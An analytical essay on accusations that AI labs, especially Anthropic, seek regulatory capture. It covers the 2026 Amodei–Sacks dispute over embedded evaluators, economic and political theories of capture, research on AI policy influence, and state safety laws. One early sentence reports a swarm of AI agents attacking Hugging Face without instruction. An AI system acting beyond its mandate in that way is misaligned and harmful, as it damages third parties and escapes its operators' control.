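# Regulatory Capture and the Revolving Door in AI Safety Policy: How to Judge the Accusation

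## The accusation and the people and bodies it names

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics often pair this charge with a complaint about the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the firms or groups those posts affect. Both terms come from the study of older industries such as airlines, banks and drug makers. Since 2023, critics have applied them to the AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and above all to Anthropic. They say the labs use warnings about the dangers of AI to win rules that suit them, and that people from the labs' own circle would then enforce those rules. Many people in that circle have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or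 career.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI systems had started to help build their own successors, which was speeding up progress. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being told to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio objected in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) that he never explained how he arrived at that forecast.

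Amodei wanted every leading lab to host embedded evaluators. Evaluators are outside bodies that test a lab's models or review its safety practices but have no legal powers. Embedded evaluators have staff inside the lab with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He conceded that some of the coordination between labs would be "legally challenging" without government support, because competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.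 According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would be free to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

Amodei named one candidate, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. He named it as an example ("such as METR"), but critics often omit this and describe METR as Anthropic's chosen inspector. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator too, for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

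Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the essay and said that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators as well, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* recounts. David Sacks answered both men on 13 September. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 and then took a leading seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. (His own investments had drawn scrutiny by then, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.)

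Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length a post on X in which Sacks told the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the two labs had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could do this without anyone's permission. He argued that they did not need a suspension of antitrust law, or an approval process that would supersede product liability, a maker's duty to pay for the harm its product does. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," he added, and he saw no reason for the same evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He said the labs would earn goodwill if they slowed down unconditionally, but if they demanded their preferred regulation in return, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

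That test of motive is weaker than it looks, because a lab that sincerely wants to slow down but fears being overtaken will ask for a rule that binds everyone, and so will a lab that wants to hobble its rivals. Amodei gave the sincere reason, saying in a passage quoted by The American Conservative that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also said companies should set standards among themselves in the meantime, since laws take time. Sacks's rejoinder depends on the rivals being too far behind to matter. Yet Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist who takes Sacks's side, puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones in a Townhall column. If he is right, a lab that slowed down alone for the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain would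 lose its lead, but the narrow gap would also give Anthropic a motive to hold Meta back. Since the request for regulation is consistent with both motives, evidence to tell them apart has to come from the text of the rules, the money, the appointments and the conduct of the people involved.

Sacks went further in the following days. He told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make advanced AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that by 16 September he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit days before Amodei's essay, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Erickson's column offers some circumstantial support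 for Sacks's suggestion. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The timing suggests that Coxon had briefed the newspaper, and the early sharing suggests that safety groups welcomed his post. Neither implicates Anthropic, and the post accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The column's details also need checking elsewhere, because it gets the day of Sacks's post wrong and Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote it with only a few edits from him.

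### Earlier versions of the charge

The accusation is about as old as the labs' requests for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Critics, many of them from start-ups and the open-source world, replied that licences would protect companies that already had the lawyers and money to get them.

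Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, gave the best-known version of the reply in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported by both Baptists, who thought drinking wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the legal shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a government-backed cartel of vendors protected by regulatory barriers. Il Foglio used the model against Amodei in 2026, casting him as both Baptist and bootlegger.

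In May 2025, on an episode of his podcast *All-In* quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Sacks accepted that loss of control over AI and mass job losses were legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence and had an agenda in doing so. On 14 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied on X with the now familiar wording of the charge, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder,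 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rebutted it a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

In March 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's permission to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he conceded in the same conversation that the motive might be ideological and have little to do with shutting out competitors. That concession weakens the claim that Anthropic is a "bootlegger", a company that supports regulation for commercial gain, though a sincere company can still steer rules in its own favour.

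The accusation against Anthropic stayed the same after its proposals changed. Until 2026 the company had mostly backed transparency bills, such as SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's call in June 2026 for mandatory testing by outside parties and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted at once that this would revive the accusation. It did, and by August Sacks was calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Talk of a permission regime fits the June 2026 proposals much better than the transparency bills Anthropic was backing when Sacks first made the accusation. He repeated it when Amodei published a second essay, on principles for legislation, on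 30 November.

### The frameworks, funders and testers

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it. The third version of Anthropic's dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Frameworks are part of the accusation because a law can copy them. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile article published in the newsletter The Dossier in May 2026, argues that a federal audit regime would turn Anthropic's existing practice into the national standard and force every competitor to adopt it or leave the market.

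Effective altruism began among philosophers and donors who wanted to compare charities by results. Part of the movement came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, and the movement's donors are now major funders of research and advocacy on the subject. The largest channel for their money is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

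METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined to lead the team, and it became a separate organisation under her in 2023. METR is best known for estimating the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete on their own. It also investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that METR raised $71 million in six months and that it refuses money from the labs it evaluates and from their employees. It does accept access to the labs' models and large amounts of free computing to test them.

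The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with the labs. Anyone who wants a federal testing regime has to decide whether CAISI, a new agency or private evaluators should run it.

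### Four claims inside one accusation

"Regulatory capture" in this dispute stands for at least four assertions:

1. The rules that the labs propose favour the labs that propose them.
2. Donors with a financial interest in the labs fund the advocacy for those rules.
3. People from the labs and the groups around them fill the government posts that write or enforce the rules.
4. The evaluators are not independent of the labs they evaluate.

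In his post of 13 September, Sacks asserts that the rules are self-serving and that METR is not independent. He alludes to donors only with the word "investors" and doesn't mention government positions. Erickson's column combines all four claims, and a reader convinced by one can easily believe the rest, though each needs its own evidence.

The argument about favourable rules rests on what economists call raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio argues that a safety measure is a burden when Anthropic adopts it alone but becomes an advantage once the state extends it to everyone, because competitors must then pay for something Anthropic has already built. Larger companies benefit further because an audit costs much the same whether a company has thousands of staff or, in The Dossier's example, seven engineers. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports the investor Michael Burry's blunter point that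 slowing development benefits incumbents just as competition is arriving. Anthropic points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported. These arguments could all count against Anthropic even if no donor held shares in it and METR were above suspicion. But a rule can help the company that proposed it while also protecting the public, so advantage alone is not capture as defined here.

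The claim about donors spread through a post of 14 September by the writer Kevin Bass (2026). Bass wrote that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock, which he valued at more than $7.7 billion, and that its money supports both METR, which assesses Anthropic, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. Alarm about AI, he argued, then creates demand for METR's services. He concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the argument without endorsing it. The valuation is arithmetically plausible, since Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. A foundation that owns shares in a company and gives grants has a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias its judgement, but the company pays nobody through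 that arrangement, so it does not support the word "payroll". Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. The incentive is also less clear than Bass suggests. A rule that slowed Anthropic's growth could shrink the foundation's assets, so the holding gives it a reason to favour rules only if they hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

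The Dossier asks who would staff the expert bodies that a federal audit law would need. It argues that AI is a small field and that nearly everyone able to judge a frontier model works at a lab or at an institution funded by the labs' circle. It was prompted by a New York Times article in which Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's adviser on AI, and Dean Ball, formerly of the Trump White House, called for mandatory audits under government oversight. The article disclosed in a parenthesis that Buchanan advises Anthropic. This documents a tie, but it doesn't show whether the tie changed what Buchanan recommended or what any official decided. An official from the safety world could just as well make decisions that Anthropic dislikes.

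Doubts about evaluators do not depend on partisan hostility to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw at will. The last point weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, where the supervisors who sit among a bank's employees have legal authority. It would hold even if METR's staff had no social ties to Anthropic. Infobae describes METR's links to the labs and to effective altruism, but found no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that a coordinated capture strategy exists.

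None of the four claims settles whether AI is dangerous. A person can think the danger real and still believe all of them.

### Critics who want stronger rules

Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics do think the danger is real. In the autumn of 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It included preemption, which means that a federal law would override state laws. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety legislation, listed the draft among actions he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's professed caution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei answered Calvin at length, citing decisions that had required some sacrifice from the company, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of a powerful model, Mythos. Mowshowitz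 accepted that the sacrifices were substantial and did not think the company was scheming.

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules heavy enough to crush start-ups, while Calvin has nearly the opposite fear, that the rules will be too light to constrain Anthropic. Either could amount to capture, since an industry can bend regulation to burden newcomers or to spare itself, but the two complaints call for different evidence and opposite remedies.

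On the left, AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from harms the same companies already cause. Others object to letting companies organise their own oversight. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked in a CNBC interview who is paying the evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries the interview, also cites critics who liken the current arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Sacks would leave disciplining the companies largely to the market and the courts. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give that job to a new cabinet-level agency.

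## What evidence would show regulatory capture

Scholars of older industries have described both the heavy rules that Sacks fears and the light ones that Calvin fears, and several ways an industry can bring them about. It can ask lawmakers for a barrier against newcomers, ally itself with sincere campaigners, wait for the public to lose interest in an agency, or lead officials to share its views. Theories about these methods make different predictions about the text of a rule or the conduct of the people who enforce it.

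### Why an industry would want regulation

The best-known theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four benefits an industry can seek from that power: a cash subsidy, a barrier to new competitors, measures against substitute products (as butter producers wanted against margarine), or fixed prices.

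Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer a barrier against new competitors to a cash subsidy. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although by his account $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. But every new refiner could have claimed a share of the cash. Voters put up with such schemes because each loses too little to bother learning the details, while the industry can repay a political party with votes and money. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new trunk line since Congress created the board in 1938.

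Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States tended to set stricter limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the highways were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on the dates when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, gave results that he admitted were not robust. In both tests he compared rules with interests, but he did not trace what the railways or the barbers did to obtain those rules.

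He also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators often favour them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. An exemption for small developers in an AI bill is therefore weak evidence that the lab backing the bill is generous, since legislators have their own reasons to include one.

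A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after Stigler's article argues that he overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version of the theory, in which a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large companies. Drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and big firms can afford this far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. A law requiring audits of AI models could easily follow the same pattern.

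In 1976 Bruce Yandle, whose theory of bootleggers and Baptists Andreessen later borrowed, joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to fight the expensive ones. But he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some industry representatives did not oppose the costly rules and even worried that he might get rid of them. This led him to conclude that companies want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written rule can protect them from all three while the public sees only its stated purpose. Regulators have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

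This theory predicts durable rules, because the campaigners and the companies will both resist repeal. It also suggests looking at the details of a rule. If a provision raises rivals' costs and does nothing for safety, the Baptists had no reason to ask for it, so either the bootleggers did or the regulator found it convenient. Yandle's own examples show how hard it is to tell which. Regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a single target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well at much lower cost. That rule could have protected somebody's market, but a regulator who likes uniform rules would have written the same one. Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* calls his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

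### How officials come to share an industry's view

Stigler and Yandle mostly explain why a rule exists. The political scientist Marver Bernstein was more interested in what happens to an agency after it is created. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a life cycle in which public anger at an industry produces an agency that is combative at first. Then the public and the legislature lose interest, leaving the agency to deal every day with the companies it regulates. It comes to value their good opinion and eventually protects them.

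Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it grew older. Writers on capture often cite the letter, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted this. Confirming the prediction would require evidence that the commission's decisions increasingly favoured the railways over time.

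America's AI testing body dates only from 2023, so it is too young to be a test of Bernstein's theory that independent officials gradually come to share the industry's outlook. The Dossier raises a different worry, that the staff of a federal audit body would share the labs' outlook from their first day.

James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) offers a better explanation for that case. Kwak, a law professor, thought that bribes and the hope of a banker's salary did not fully explain why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before 2008, since many officials sincerely believed that free financial markets served the public. He argued that officials are more likely to accept a position when it comes from someone they regard as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network.

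He supported each mechanism with experiments. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In an American experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These experiments show that group and status matter when strangers divide small sums, but not how much either matters to an official who has to apply a statute and whose decisions a court can review.

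Kwak drew his evidence from the history of banking. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks, proposed to override more of the state laws that applied to them. It received over 2,700 letters, and the great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so serving officials and the people lobbying them were often former colleagues. Kwak also describes a bank executive who, in 2010, introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the government's new consumer protection team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator.

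Kwak argues that this sort of influence grows when an issue is complicated and the agency has little capacity to study it, which describes AI well. It can also affect officials who have no financial interest. But shared identity does not always favour industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment from companies. An official who entered AI policy because she feared the technology might feel loyal to the safety researchers at a lab and still distrust its commercial plans. Evidence of her friendships would not show whether loyalty or distrust guided her decisions.

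When readers asked how he could show that cultural influence decides outcomes, Kwak (2016) replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "I completely concede the identification problem." He accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. He still thought it a mistake to guard only against bribery just because bribery is easier to detect. That seems right as advice to someone designing an agency, but it doesn't justify accusing a particular official of being captured.

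### The standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited the book in which Kwak's chapter appears, and they wrote its introduction out of impatience with careless accusations. After the financial crisis they kept meeting claims that some agency had been captured, and few of the claims came with thorough evidence. Their definition of capture requires that the shift towards the industry be consistent or repeated, and that it come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser therefore has three things to show:

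1. What the public interest requires in this case, in terms specific enough for someone else to dispute.
2. That policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
3. That the industry acted with the aim of causing this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss included the third requirement to counter a habit of reasoning that they trace to Stigler, who held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, whoever gains from a rule must have been behind it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that almost every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, and no evidence could disprove the theory.

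Carpenter and Moss discuss large American textile firms that stopped asking the government to change a federal standard on cotton dust after spending the money to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that it could also have survived through inertia, public support, or the general difficulty of changing anything in American government. Like Viscusi, Il Foglio and The Dossier argue from who benefits when they say that Anthropic would gain from a law that made its existing safety practices compulsory. They may be right about the gain, but to show capture they would also need evidence that Anthropic shaped the law to obtain it at the public's expense.

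For the same reason, a company's support for a rule does not prove capture by itself. A lab might back an audit law because it fears a competitor's recklessness, wants to hobble that competitor, or expects a harsher rule otherwise. Opposition does not prove innocence either, since a company can also profit from having no rule. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character for whom "every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive".

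They call the opposite problem corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules or their enforcement. They think most of the plausible cases of recent decades have been corrosive. An industry can weaken rules through preemption, as in Kwak's banking case. Calvin's complaint about the federal bill that Anthropic drafted falls in this category. It needs the same proof as Sacks's complaint, including a reason to think the state laws served the public better than the federal one would.

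Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose an ideal version of a rule would leave the public $100 million a year better off than no rule. If lobbying reduces that benefit to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public still gains from the rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a $20 million loss, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the rule were repealed or completely replaced. Because the distinction depends on the result, a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry can still be only weakly captured. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say that most regulation probably suffers from some undue influence, but they suspect that strong capture is far less common. Critics who demand abolition as soon as they find industry influence haven't checked whether the rule still does more good than harm.

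This standard is very hard to meet. Philip Wallach, in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss, who devised it, may not have a single uncontroversial case. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest, but even there they found the industry's intent and effect hard to prove. They concede that their standard may cause people to miss real capture, but they think false accusations are now the more common error. If an accuser can't prove capture by this standard, the lab may still have shaped the rule in its favor, and the sensible verdict is often that nobody knows.

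### What researchers have found in AI policy

Several features of AI make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid change, companies that know far more than their regulators, and a concentration of resources in few hands. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it, and those companies have a stake in the advice they give. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, might try to steer a central AI regulator to protect themselves. Both works give reasons to expect influence from some group, but neither measures how much there has been.

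Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked people who might know. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) they interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences it in the United States. The experts most often named the following channels:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
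| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (control over what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Their view is closer to Calvin's than to Sacks's.

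The counts suggest where to look, but they record only how many people mentioned a channel, not how strong it is or whether it ever changed a decision. Seventeen people in a small field will also have read much of the same news and heard many of the same stories, so the fifteen mentions of agenda-setting are not independent observations. Much of what the experts described is also ordinary politics. Every campaign group tries to set the agenda, and this becomes capture only if the other parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard hold. The interviews also predate the proposals of 2026, so they can't settle whether Anthropic's call for embedded evaluators was sincere.

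When an American agency considers a new rule, it usually invites written comments from the public. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the theory that companies can win at this stage by overwhelming officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related consultations by ten federal agencies, using language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. Businesses should have supplied the most evidence if this mechanism were at work, but in comments of equal length they supplied less than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

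The word "alone" matters because a company that can meet with the head of an agency has less need to support its written comments with citations. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its longest technical material. And it measured what commenters submitted, not whether the submissions affected decisions. Other research that Tran and colleagues review suggests caution about assuming that they did. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them. Yet earlier studies, also in their review, found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules.

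Their review also covers an argument by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. If that is correct, a lab could gain from talk of danger without asking for any binding rule. The mechanism is plausible, but showing that it operated in a given case would require evidence that officials were considering stricter measures and dropped them because of the claims. None of this research documents such a case involving Anthropic or any other lab.

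### An invented case: a lab whose friends run the audits

Suppose a lab called Alder campaigns for a law requiring every developer of powerful models to pass a yearly audit. A new federal office will run the audits. Its director once shared a house with Alder's head of policy, and several of her staff come from a nonprofit that Alder's early investors fund. Alder already does most of the required tests, so the law will cost it $1 million a year, compared with $6 million for its smaller competitor, Birch.

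The motive, benefit and friendships in that paragraph match most of what critics say about Anthropic, but they do not yet amount to capture. The accuser still has to say what the law should have looked like. Suppose that engineers with no stake in either company had proposed an audit law a year earlier that let developers use any test that reliably detects certain dangers, and had estimated that it would leave the public $100 million a year better off after all costs. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary will reject that estimate and see only the costs. Two honest people can therefore disagree about whether a lab has captured the same law because they disagree about the risk, which evidence about friendships will not resolve.

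The law matches the proposal except for one clause, which requires every developer to use test software that Alder built, although two other products detect the same dangers equally well. The clause accounts for $4 million of Birch's $6 million. It also reduces the public's gain to $70 million, counting the costs to all developers and their customers. On the engineers' view of the public interest, the clause has moved policy away from that interest and towards Alder's.

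The remaining question is how the clause got into the bill. Suppose the legislative committee's files show that it first appeared in a memo from Alder, that the staff copied it into the bill after a meeting, and that an Alder manager had written in an email that it would "keep Birch busy for two years". Evidence of capture is rarely stronger than this. If the files instead show that the staff wrote the clause before Alder contacted them, because they had heard of no other software, then the clause is a mistake that happened to benefit Alder. The case is harder to judge if Alder proposed the clause because it honestly believed its software was the best. Carpenter and Moss count a rule as captured only if the company knowingly pushed it away from the public interest, so an honest error would not qualify. This will often be the relevant case for people who sincerely fear AI, and outsiders who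 can't see their private messages may never be able to distinguish it from deliberate capture.

If the accuser proves the charge, the capture is weak, because the public still gains $70 million a year. Congress should delete the clause and keep the audits. Repeal would make sense only if the law as a whole did more harm than good, for example by driving every competitor out of the market.

The director's friendship needs separate examination because even a well-written law can be applied badly. Her tie to Alder is a conflict of interest from the day she takes the job, but showing that it affects her work requires comparing her office's decisions. If the office repeatedly passes Alder with faults for which it fails Birch, without a technical reason, the audits favour Alder. If it treats both alike, or is harder on Alder, the friendship has had no visible effect. Ideally, one would also know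 what a director without the friendship would have decided. Studies of officials who change sides and experiments on auditors are designed to answer that question by comparing many people, which is rarely possible with a single appointment.

Suppose her office favours Alder only because she trusts her old friends there, and nobody at Alder helped to get her appointed or asked her for anything. By the strict definition this is not capture, since the company did not act, but it is close to what Kwak described and the public loses just as much. A government can keep her away from Alder's audits because of her ties to the company, without waiting for proof of either.

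### Three tests

The table restates the standard as questions that apply both to a lab asking for regulation and to a company or investor campaigning against it. For an opponent of regulation, "the provision" may be an exemption, a delay or a federal override of state law.

| Test | Would support a finding of capture | Not enough alone | Would count against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The provision helps the company at the public's expense | The company supports the rule or profits from it | The public gains as much as it would from the best available alternative |
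| Through which channel? | Drafts, messages, payments or appointments link the company's deliberate effort to the decision | A shared funder, former employer or circle of friends | Officials chose the provision before the company approached them |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Earlier drafts, or similar decisions by officials without ties, served the public better | The company asked and the government agreed | Officials without ties made the same decision on the same facts |

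## Who gains from the rules the labs propose

Most of the duties that American law now places on the labs began as voluntary promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish similar frameworks.

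By June 2025 Amodei wanted a law to hold everyone to such promises. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and he argued in the New York Times for a federal transparency standard instead. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his argument that the leading labs already disclosed how they tested their models but might lose the incentive to do so as the models grew more powerful. A law that requires what a company already does can therefore serve the public by stopping the company from abandoning the practice. It can also burden competitors who never made the promise.

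### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it leaves each lab to decide how much risk is acceptable.

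New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to the California law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the measures in California, New York and Illinois, and shows that Illinois has followed the same pattern in SB 315.

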